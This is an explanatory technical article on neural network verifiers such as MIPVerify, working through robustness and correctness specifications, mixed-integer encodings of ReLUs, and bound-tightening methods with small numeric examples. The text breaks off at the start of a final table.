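# Neural network verifiers such as MIPVerify: robustness checks and other correctness properties

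## What a neural network verifier proves

A neural network verifier takes a trained network and an exact statement about its outputs, and tries either to prove the statement or to find an input that makes it false. MIPVerify, which three researchers at MIT wrote, is one such program. Engineers more commonly test a network on a few thousand examples held back from training and count its mistakes. The count indicates how well the network handles similar inputs, but a network accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, and it may fail on some of the others. A verifier instead analyzes the network's weights, and can prove that a statement holds for every input in a region.

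### Networks and specifications

A verifier treats a neural network as a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. For example, a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit becomes a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network turns these into ten scores, one per digit, and the predicted label is the digit with the highest score. A network that assigns labels this way is called a classifier. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(x) = max(x, 0).

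Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to read. It takes two numbers, has three ReLUs, and outputs

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always come to x₂, and the first adds whatever x₁ has in excess of it, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the wiring and changes the weights to numbers of the untidy sort that training produces:

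0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), this second network outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. It seems to compute an approximate maximum. To decide whether it does, we need a specification that states how close the output must be to the true maximum, and for which inputs.

A specification consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) expresses this as "for all x in X, f(x) is in Y", where f is the network, X is the set of inputs in question and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. In practice, linear inequalities usually describe both sets, and X is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition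 (VNN-COMP) uses the same form. Each problem consists of a precondition, a postcondition, a network and a time limit, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

The idea comes from ordinary software. Yang and Rinard's lecture slides, *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, begin with a program that computes square roots. The precondition is x ≥ 0. The postcondition is that f(x) ≥ 0 and (1 − ε)x ≤ f(x)² ≤ (1 + ε)x, where ε is a small tolerance. A comparable specification for Bollig's second network would be that, for all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10, the output is within 1 of the larger number. This postcondition mentions the input as well as the output. To state it in terms of the output alone, we can subtract Bollig's first network, which computes the exact maximum, from the second. This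 gives a slightly bigger network whose only output is the error, and Y is then the interval from −1 to 1.

### Robustness and correctness

Local robustness fits the same form. Pick one input x₀, a distance ε and a label i*. Then

X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε} and Y = {y : y_i* > y_j for every other label j}.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, X contains every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x₀ by at most ε. If i* is the label that the network gives to x₀, the property is that no such change alters the label.

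A correctness property specifies what the output must be. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as requiring a correct output, within a specified tolerance, for every input of interest. The square-root and maximum specifications are examples. Yang and Rinard note that robustness concerns only a local region and requires the output there to be "stable, but not necessarily correct".

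Local robustness and correctness do not imply each other. Suppose the task is to name the larger of two numbers. A network that outputs the scores (1, 0) for every input always answers "the first", so it is robust at every point but wrong on half of them. A network that outputs its two inputs as the scores is right for every pair of unequal numbers. At (5, 5.01), however, moving each number 0.005 toward the other produces a tie, and moving them slightly further changes the correct answer and the network's answer with it. This network therefore fails local robustness at that point for any ε of 0.005 or more, even though it makes no mistakes.

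*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), the paper behind MIPVerify, uses the true label of x₀ as i*, not the predicted one. An input that the network misclassifies therefore fails immediately, and the constant network above would fail half its checks. With this choice, a proof shows that the network is right at x₀, and right throughout the surrounding ball if the true label is the same everywhere in it. That assumption is reasonable for small changes in brightness to a clear picture of a 7, but false for (5, 5.01).

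Even so, the guarantee covers only images inside the ball. Suppose a network is provably robust, in the stronger sense, at every image of a test set, with ε = 0.1, and someone writes a new 7. The new image almost certainly differs from each test image by more than 0.1 in at least one of its 784 pixels, so it lies outside all the balls and none of the proofs applies to it. A proof for every picture of a 7 would need a precondition that picks out exactly those pictures. Bollig notes that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. This difficulty is one reason robustness became the usual property to verify.

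### Testing, attacking and proving

Bollig's second network illustrates the differences between these three activities. Suppose someone claims that its output is always within 1 of the larger input. The three outputs above are tests, and they support the claim, since each has an error of at most 0.21. An attack is a deliberate search for an input that refutes the claim, and here a short search finds one. At (−5, −5), all three ReLUs output zero, so the network outputs 0.07 when the correct answer is −5.

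The claim is true for numbers between 0 and 10, but no number of tests would establish that. One proof divides this square of inputs according to where the network's three ReLUs switch on or off. The first never receives a negative input within the square, and the other two switch along two straight lines that cut the square into three triangles. On each triangle, both the network and the true maximum are linear, so the error is linear too. A linear function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so it is enough to check the error at the triangles' five distinct corners.

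| Input | Output | Larger input | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.070 | 0 | 0.070 |
| (10, 0) | 10.853 | 10 | 0.853 |
| (10, 0.885) | 10.011 | 10 | 0.011 |
| (10, 10) | 9.994 | 10 | 0.006 |
| (0, 10) | 10.042 | 10 | 0.042 |

The error never exceeds 0.853 anywhere on the square, so the claim holds with a tolerance of 1. It fails with a tolerance of 0.5, and (10, 0) is a counterexample. A network with thousands of ReLUs can have far too many linear pieces to list like this, so verifiers are designed largely to avoid listing them all.

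Researchers run attacks on real classifiers by computer, typically by following the gradient of the scores towards a wrong label. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust. Tjeng and colleagues note that several defences for classifiers looked effective until somebody devised a new kind of attack.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) give a more controlled demonstration in *SoundnessBench*. They trained networks to contain counterexamples that attacks miss. Each network had to misclassify certain planted points by only a small margin and withstand attacks elsewhere. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. Anyone who relied on attacks alone would have wrongly judged the network robust at each of these inputs.

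### Soundness, completeness and "unknown"

A verifier may return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is correct. They treat termination, the requirement that the verifier always finishes, as a separate condition.

Incomplete verifiers are faster but leave some properties undecided. For example, the output of Bollig's second network never exceeds 12 when both inputs are between 0 and 10, since its true maximum is 10.853. A fast verifier might try to prove this by bounding each ReLU separately. The three ReLUs can reach 5.3, 11.3 and 10.3 on this square, which gives an upper bound of 20.825 once the output weights and constant are applied. The bound is loose because the second ReLU peaks at (0, 10) and the third at (10,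 0), so no single input maximizes both. A verifier with only this bound cannot rule out an output above 12 and has to return "unknown". The method is still sound, since the true output never exceeds the bound, and it could prove with little computation that the output stays below 25.

Complete verifiers avoid this by reasoning about the exact set of outputs, and they resolve every query given enough time. This may take very long, so users set a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one because it resolves only a fraction of queries, although a longer limit will resolve more.

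The unresolved fraction depends heavily on the network. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen ran 10,000 robustness queries on each of six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. As Ladner and colleagues report, he used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that is exact in principle and came first in that year's competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) ran out of time, with rates ranging from 1.3% for the easiest network to 14.3% for the hardest. On the hardest network, the verifier certified 60.28% of the test images, so that network's adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

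A verifier that is sound in theory can also have bugs in its code. A false "holds" is harder to detect than a false "violated", because a verifier that answers "violated" must supply an input that anyone can run the network on, while "holds" comes with no comparable evidence. In VNN-COMP 2023, the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark, and no other entrant could refute any of them. Zhou and colleagues report that the result was later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. The counterexamples they planted also exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and a third verifier, NeuralSAT. The competition penalizes wrong answers heavily. It deducts 150 points for each one, while a correct answer earns 10 and "unknown" or a timeout earns none.

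Rounding causes a smaller difficulty with counterexamples. Many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but actual software rounds, so the results can differ near the boundary of Y. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the specification exactly in a fixed reference run. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns its points but cannot overturn the proof.

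### What a verifier returns

Most verifiers return an explanation along with the verdict, and Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of answer. One is a counterexample result, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y, such as (10, 0) when the tolerance is 0.5.

An adversarial result is a distance. It says how far from x₀ one must go to reach an output outside Y:

min ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f(x) ∉ Y.

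For the network that passes its two inputs through as scores, the value at (3, 7) is 2, because the nearest tie is at (5, 5). When Y requires the true label to win, this distance is the minimum adversarial distortion. The property holds for every ε below this distance and fails for every other ε, so computing the distance settles robustness for all ε at once. A verifier that only checks whether the property holds for a given ε can approximate the distance by binary search.

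A reachability result is the set of all outputs that the network produces over X. For Bollig's second network on the square, this set is the interval from 0.07 to 10.853. The property holds exactly when the set lies inside Y, so the same result can be used to check many postconditions.

MIPVerify gives adversarial results, and Liu and colleagues class it as complete. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake first posted their paper on it in 2017 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019. The tool is a package for the programming language Julia. It rewrites the network and the property as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and passes this to a general-purpose solver such as Gurobi or HiGHS. Its documentation lists two uses: finding the closest adversarial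 example to a chosen input, and proving that none exists within some bounded family of perturbations. Both uses concern robustness, but Tjeng and colleagues begin their paper with the wider problem of determining whether some property of the output holds for all inputs in a bounded region.

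## Writing a network and a property as a mixed-integer program

A linear program minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers do this efficiently even with a great many variables. Most of a neural network fits this form, because multiplying by weights and adding constants are linear operations. ReLUs do not fit, because each follows one linear rule for negative inputs and another for positive ones. For each ReLU whose input could be either negative or positive, MIPVerify adds a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on which rule applies. This turns the linear program into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is harder to solve because each added 0–1 variable doubles the number of possible cases.

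A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show the procedure. It has two ReLUs and two scores:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- score A = h₁
- score B = h₂ + 0.1

At (0.8, 0.2), score A is 0.6 and score B is 0.1, so the label is A. The network is robust at this point if the label stays A when each input moves by up to 0.2, that is, everywhere in the square where x₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.4.

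### Encoding a ReLU

Write the ReLU as y = max(x, 0), where x is the number that enters it, and suppose that x always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues replace the ReLU with four linear constraints and one binary variable, a:

| Constraint | When a = 0 | When a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ x | y ≥ x | y ≥ x |
| y ≤ u·a | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ u |
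| y ≤ x − l(1 − a) | y ≤ x − l | y ≤ x |

When a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y to be zero. Then y ≥ x allows only inputs that are zero or negative, and y ≤ x − l repeats the lower bound x ≥ l. When a = 1, the constraints y ≥ x and y ≤ x force y to equal x. Then y ≥ 0 allows only inputs that are zero or positive, and y ≤ u repeats the upper bound x ≤ u. A nonzero x therefore determines a, since a positive x has no solution with a = 0 and a negative x has none with a = 1. At x = 0, either value of a gives y = 0.

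If l is zero or more, the single equation y = x replaces all of this. If u is zero or less, the equation is y = 0 instead. In either case, the ReLU is called stable and needs no binary variable. A ReLU whose input can take both signs is unstable. In the square around (0.8, 0.2), the input to h₁ ranges from 0.2 to 1, so h₁ is stable and equals x₁ − x₂. The input to h₂ ranges from −0.4 to 0.4, so h₂ is unstable.

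A preliminary computation supplies l and u. If they were too narrow, the program would leave out things that the network can really do, and a proof from it would be worthless. Bounds that are too wide do no such damage, but they slow the solver down. Solvers begin by dropping the whole-number requirement and letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, called the relaxation. For a ReLU the relaxation permits every pair (x, y) in a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its upper edge is the line

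y = u(x − l)/(u − l).

For x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows h₂ to reach 0.2 if the bounds are −0.4 and 0.4, and 0.5 if they are −1 and 1. Tjeng and colleagues prove that, for a given l and u, no convex region smaller than the triangle contains all the true pairs.

### Encoding a maximum

Some networks contain max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several numbers, and a robustness check may need the largest of several wrong scores. To encode y = max(x₁, …, xₘ), where each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, Tjeng and colleagues give every xᵢ its own binary variable aᵢ and require exactly one of them to be 1. For each i they then add

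y ≥ xᵢ and y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(u′ᵢ − lᵢ),

where u′ᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other numbers. The aᵢ that equals 1 forces y = xᵢ. For the others, the added term is big enough to make the upper limit harmless.

Suppose the three numbers are p between 2 and 5, q between 1 and 4, and r between 0 and 1.5. The maximum y is at least 2 because p is, so r can never be the maximum and drops out of the program. The remaining upper bounds on y are y ≤ p + 2(1 − a_p) and y ≤ q + 4(1 − a_q). If a_p = 1, then a_q = 0 and y = p, so the second bound becomes p ≤ q + 4, which always holds because p is at most 5 and q is at least 1. The constraint y ≥ q still applies, so the solver can set a_p = 1 only when p ≥ q.

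*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) builds the maximum of four numbers from three two-way maxima, each with three binary variables. This takes nine binary variables in all, while the formulation above needs at most four.

### Which questions fit

With these pieces, Tjeng and colleagues can write a verification problem as a MILP exactly when it meets three conditions. The network must consist of piecewise-linear layers. The property must combine linear conditions on the output with "and" or "or". The set of inputs to be checked must be a union of polyhedra, which are flat-sided regions defined by linear inequalities.

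Most layers in an image classifier meet the piecewise-linear requirement. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, and so are batch normalization and dropout after training. Softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, involves exponentials and is not piecewise linear, but a verifier can often leave it out because it never changes which label comes first. Cheng and colleagues also express probability ratios without softmax, since one label is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least the natural logarithm of α. For example, a label is at least twice as probable as another when its score is at least about 0.693 higher. The arctangent, a smooth activation function, is not piecewise linear either. Cheng and colleagues approximate its central part by a quadratic formula with an error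 below 0.0038, so they need a solver for quadratic constraints and get only an approximate answer.

A verifier looks for a counterexample, so the program encodes the negation of the property. If the property uses "or", for example that at least one of two scores is positive, a counterexample must make both scores zero or negative, and both conditions can go into the same program. Robustness uses "and", because the true label must score higher than every other label, so a counterexample needs only one wrong label that scores at least as high. One could run a separate program for each wrong label, but Tjeng and colleagues instead encode the maximum of the wrong labels' scores and look for an allowed input at which it exceeds the true label's score. If the program has no solution, the network is robust at that image.

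The ℓ∞ ball around an image is a box, and therefore a polyhedron. Further inequalities keep every pixel between 0 and 1. If the region has several parts, such as all inputs with x₁ below 0.2 or above 0.8, the verifier can check each part in turn.

Robustness is thus only one of the properties that can be checked this way. The condition does not require the region to surround a known example, so the property could be that the small network must answer A whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by a stated amount. The property also need not concern labels. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) ask the more general question of whether any input in one set can produce an output in another, where linear constraints define both sets. They prove that this is possible exactly when the corresponding MILP has a solution. They describe the search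 for adversarial inputs as the special case in which the input set lies around a specific input.

### Checking robustness in the example

For the square around (0.8, 0.2), the program has the variables x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂ and a, and these constraints:

- 0.6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.4
- h₁ = x₁ − x₂
- h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1
- h₂ ≤ 0.4a
- h₂ ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1 + 0.4(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

The difference A − B equals h₁ − h₂ − 0.1. The solver can either look for a point where this difference is zero or less, or find its smallest value. The network is robust on the square if the smallest value is positive.

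Interval arithmetic, the method that estimates it with the least computation, bounds each quantity separately. Here h₁ is at least 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.4, so A − B is at least 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.3. Because this estimate is negative, it proves nothing. Like the earlier bound on Bollig's network, it combines extremes that no single input produces.

The linear relaxation accounts for how the two ReLUs depend on the same inputs. Its solution is the point (0.6, 0.4) with a = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.2, where A is 0.2 and B is 0.3. The bound improves to −0.1 but is still negative. In the actual network, h₂ is 0 at (0.6, 0.4) and A wins by 0.1, so the relaxation's solution is not a real counterexample.

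To get the exact answer, the solver tries both values of a. With a = 0, h₂ is zero and x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. The difference is then x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, which is smallest at (0.6, 0.4), where it equals 0.1. With a = 1, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, so x₁ cancels and the difference is 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at most 0.4. The difference is positive in both cases, so every input in the square receives the label A.

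This is a small example of branch and bound, in which the solver splits a problem into cases, bounds each one and discards those that cannot contain a counterexample. A hundred unstable ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of binary values. The solver can avoid checking most of them by fixing only a few variables at a time, because a positive bound from the relaxation rules out every combination that contains those fixed values.

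### Finding the nearest adversarial example

To compute the minimum adversarial distortion, the verifier minimizes the distance from the input to a point where a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. Distances involve absolute values, which are not linear, but Tjeng and colleagues handle them without adding binary variables.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the program adds one variable, ε, and requires ε ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and ε ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every input j, where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. When ε is minimized, it equals the largest single change. For the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, each input gets its own variable δⱼ with the same two constraints, and the solver minimizes their sum. The ℓ₂ norm, ordinary straight-line distance, needs no extra variables because minimizing its square, the sum of (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)², gives the same point. This objective is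 quadratic, so it requires a solver for mixed-integer quadratic programs.

In the example, the inputs can now be anywhere between 0 and 1, so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four cases. For each case, the table gives the ℓ∞ distance from (0.8, 0.2) to the nearest point in that case where B wins or ties.

| h₁ | h₂ | Condition for B to win or tie | Distance | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
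| on | off | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1 | 0.25 | (0.55, 0.45) |
| on | on | x₂ ≥ 0.45 | 0.25 | any from (0.55, 0.45) to (1, 0.45) |
| off | off | always met | 0.30 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| off | on | always met | 0.30 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The minimum adversarial distortion is therefore 0.25. At (0.55, 0.45) both scores equal 0.1, and an arbitrarily small further step gives the label B. Solvers accept "less than or equal to" constraints but not "strictly less than" ones, so the nearest point they return typically lies on the boundary between two labels, as it does here.

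The choice of norm affects which example the solver returns. Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ the distance in this network is also 0.25, but the only nearest point is (0.8, 0.45), which changes only x₂. The point (0.55, 0.45) changes both inputs and is at an ℓ₁ distance of 0.5. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, saw a similar effect in images of handwritten digits. When they minimized the ℓ₁ distance, changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough to make the network misclassify the digit. When they also limited the change in each pixel to 0.2, more pixels had to change.

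### Other encodings from 2017

Tjeng and colleagues compare their verifier with four others from 2017 that use MILPs. These four differ more in their aims than in their mathematics.

Cheng and colleagues wanted a measure of a classifier as a whole. For a given class, they consider every input that the network assigns to it with enough confidence, and find the smallest total change to any such input that makes at least k other classes equally probable. They used k = 2 in their experiments. The starting image and the change to it are both unknowns, whereas the example above fixed the starting point at (0.8, 0.2).

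Lomuscio and Maganti applied their method to a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network takes four inputs, the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, and outputs one score for pushing left and another for pushing right. In one query, they checked whether the score for pushing right could be less than 100 above the score for pushing left, over a range of states in which the pole leans to the right. The solver found no such state. Because rounding can make a solver report that a reachable output is unreachable, they allowed small violations of each layer's constraints, had the solver minimize the total violation, and capped that total at one millionth in most of their tests.

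Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, compute the range of a network's output over a polyhedron of inputs. To limit its use of the MILP, their tool, Sherlock, starts from a sample point and climbs towards higher outputs by solving a linear program within each linear piece of the network. When it can climb no further, a MILP checks whether any input gives an output higher by at least a small tolerance δ. If so, the climb resumes from that input; otherwise, the maximum is known to within δ. Every round raises the estimate by at least δ, so the procedure must end. Dutta and colleagues propose it for robustness and for controllers, where an output outside its limits could lock a robotic arm.

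Fischetti and Jo instead split the ReLU's input into a positive part and a negative part, both at least zero, and use a binary variable to force one of them to be zero. They point out that any choice of input extends to a full solution, since the input determines every later value in the network. An optimizer therefore always has a valid starting point and can improve on one found by a fast gradient method. They also show that the model is easy to adapt to different questions. To find adversarial digits, they required the score of a chosen wrong digit to exceed all others by at least 20%, which took one linear constraint for each of the other digits. To find the input that most activates a given hidden unit, they kept the network's constraints and replaced only the objective.

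Tjeng and colleagues report that the verifiers of Cheng, Lomuscio and Dutta replaced the two bounds with a single constant M, at least as large as both u and −l. This is correct but loosens the relaxation whenever u and −l differ. For a ReLU whose input lies between −0.1 and 5, the relaxation with separate bounds allows an output of at most 0.098 when the input is zero, while M = 5 allows 2.5. On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that replacing the separate bounds with one constant raised the average time per image from 3.52 seconds to 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing bounds for the ReLUs. Fischetti and Jo had already used separate bounds.

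Later work still uses the version with separate bounds. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents the MILP encoding as the successor to earlier encodings that had to write the two cases of every ReLU as alternatives in a logical formula, which produced too many branches in large networks. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses MIPVerify's ReLU constraints to analyze feedback systems controlled by a neural network rather than classifiers.

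### A tighter ReLU

The triangle is the tightest possible relaxation of a ReLU if we know only the range of its total input. But that total is a weighted sum of several numbers, each with its own bounds, and the encoding ignores their individual values. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* how much tightness this can lose and how to recover it.

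The example network shows where the loss comes from. The input to h₂ is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is zero both at (0.8, 0.2), the middle of the square, and at the corner (0.6, 0.4). The standard relaxation lets h₂ reach 0.2 at both points. No convex relaxation can avoid this in the middle, because (0.8, 0.2) lies halfway between (0.6, 0), where h₂ is 0, and (1, 0.4), where it is 0.4. The corner does not lie between any other points of the square, so a tighter convex relaxation could hold h₂ to its true value of zero there. The standard relaxation failed to prove robustness because it allowed 0.2 at the corner.

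Anderson and colleagues close the gap with more inequalities. Suppose the ReLU's input is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. For every subset I of the inputs, they add

y ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢUᵢ)·a,

with Lᵢ and Uᵢ exchanged wherever the weight is negative. For h₂ there are four subsets. The empty set and the full set give back the two upper limits of the standard encoding. The set containing only x₁ gives h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.6, and the set containing only x₂ gives h₂ ≤ x₂. With the first of these new limits, the relaxation gives

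A − B = x₁ − x₂ − h₂ − 0.1 ≥ 0.5 − x₂ ≥ 0.1.

This is the exact answer, and the solver reaches it without trying either value of a.

The gain can be far larger when a ReLU has many inputs. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a ReLU that sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ. When the inputs alternate between these two extremes, their sum is zero. The tightest convex relaxation then allows only an output of zero, but the standard encoding allows γn/2, which is 39.2 for 784 pixels and γ = 0.1.

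The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so a ReLU connected to 784 pixels has too many inequalities to write down. Anderson and colleagues start from the standard encoding, solve the relaxation, and add only an inequality that the solution violates. Finding the most violated inequality is quick because comparing two numbers for each input determines whether that input belongs in I. At the false counterexample above, where x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4 and a = 0.5, only x₁ belongs in I. The resulting inequality, h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.6, rules out that point.

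An older formulation is equally tight for a single ReLU and has few constraints, but it needs a separate copy of the inputs for every ReLU. A first layer of 100 ReLUs on a 784-pixel image would add 78,500 continuous variables, compared with 100 in the standard encoding. Anderson and colleagues found that this growth quickly becomes a burden. Their method adds no variables, and in their tests on digit classifiers, a few rounds of added inequalities cut Gurobi's solving time by orders of magnitude. The tightness holds only for each ReLU taken alone. When a network combines several unstable ReLUs, its relaxation can still be loose, and the solver may still have to branch.

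## Why small input regions make exact solving feasible

Before the main solve, MIPVerify computes the bounds l and u for the input of every ReLU. When the network's inputs can move only slightly, these bounds show that most ReLUs are stable, and the remaining program is often small enough to solve exactly.

### Three ways to bound a ReLU's input

Interval arithmetic goes through the network layer by layer. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper bound and each negative weight by its input's lower bound, then adds the results. Swapping the bounds gives the lower bound on the sum. This takes only a few matrix multiplications. In the first layer, the bounds are exact when the input region is a box, because each input can reach its extremes independently of the others.

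Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the numbers in later layers depend on the same inputs. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which one input z, between 0 and 1, feeds two ReLUs that receive 2 + z and 2 − z. Both values are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the outputs always add up to 4. Interval arithmetic puts the first output between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, which gives a sum between 3 and 5. Errors like this grow from layer to layer.

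Linear programming avoids this particular error. It minimizes and maximizes each ReLU's input using the encoding of all the earlier layers, without the whole-number requirement. In the example it gives exactly 4. This method requires solving up to two linear programs for every ReLU.

The third method keeps the whole-number requirement and solves a full MILP for each bound. This gives the true range, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs in the earlier layers. Tjeng and colleagues point out, contrary to a claim by Cheng and colleagues, that one can stop the solve early and still get a valid bound. While the solver searches for a maximum, it maintains a proven upper limit that falls as the search goes on.

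In the two-input network, these three methods gave lower bounds of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 on A − B. If A − B fed a third ReLU, only the full MILP would prove that ReLU stable.

Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit of tighter bounds in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. They used 85 problems from a VNN-COMP benchmark of digit classifiers, which had 756 ReLUs on average. They computed bounds in several ways and then gave Gurobi the resulting MILP, allowing 20 minutes in total for each problem. CROWN and α-CROWN are fast methods that carry linear bounds through the layers instead of intervals.

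| Bounds from | Unstable ReLUs | Average width of input range | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 62 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 61 | 346 s |
| Full MILP | 102 | 13 | 79 | 202 s |

Computing the full MILP bounds took two minutes on average, but it made the main solve so much easier that the total time still fell. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which uses only a few preceding layers for each bound, cut the average total to 155 seconds and solved one more problem. But they bounded the ReLUs of a layer in parallel on 512 processor threads, so the comparison would differ on an ordinary computer. With a short time budget, the fast methods solved more problems.

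Zhao and colleagues also note that CROWN and α-CROWN can never give tighter bounds than linear programming, because they use the same kind of relaxation. Newer methods therefore reserve the slow computation for selected ReLUs. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) describes a refined version of α,β-CROWN that solves full MILPs only for the first few neurons. The paper's own method solves many small MILPs, each with binary variables for a chosen few ReLUs, and handles networks of up to 20,000 neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) likewise selects a small subset of ReLUs and computes bounds that treat several of them jointly, since doing so for every ReLU takes too long.

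### Stopping once the sign is known

Tjeng and colleagues combine the cheap and expensive methods in a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening. For each ReLU, it runs as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or less, the ReLU always outputs zero, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or more, the output always equals the input, so stop.
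3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with linear programming, keeping the better of the old and new bounds.

Once a ReLU is known to be stable, tightening its bounds l and u further would not change the program, because they do not appear in the ReLU's encoding. A verifier could use the full MILP as a further stage, but Tjeng and colleagues stopped at linear programming in their experiments.

The current version of MIPVerify goes further by default. Its *Single Image* documentation lists all three methods and gives the full MILP as the default, with a limit of 20 seconds per bound when the solver is Gurobi or HiGHS. According to the *Core Operations* page, the tool stops a bounding solve once the bound passes a cutoff, and it computes a lower bound only if the upper bound is positive. If time runs out, it uses the tighter of the interval bound and the best bound the solver has proved.

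This default is sometimes slower than the alternatives. In a MIPVerify tutorial, the verifier searches for the nearest adversarial example to an image of a 7, with no limit on how far the image may change. The whole run takes 52 seconds with interval arithmetic, 44 with linear programming and 360 with full MILP bounds. Computing the MILP bounds alone takes nearly five minutes. All three runs end with a program of 60 binary variables, so the extra work on bounds did not reduce that number.

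### Ruling out labels

Bounds on the final scores simplify the problem in a similar way, because the verifier can drop from the program any wrong label that can never score highest, along with its binary variable. Suppose that, over the region, the true label scores between 2 and 5, "4" scores between 1 and 3, "9" scores between 0 and 2.5, and no other label scores above 1.5. Only "4" and "9" could outscore the true label, so the verifier can drop the other seven wrong labels. It can also stop refining the bounds on a label's score once it has dropped that label.

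On one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues could rule out 6.57 labels per image on average at ε = 0.1. For over 95% of the images, the solver finished without branching on any binary variable. Over a wide region, each label's score can vary more, so the score ranges overlap and fewer labels can be ruled out.

### The effect of region size

In the two-input network, the bounds worsen quickly as the input region grows. The table gives the ranges of the two ReLUs' inputs for regions of different sizes around (0.8, 0.2), along with the largest output that the relaxation allows h₂ when its input, and therefore its true output, is zero.

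| Distance | Input to h₁ | Input to h₂ | Relaxation's h₂ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
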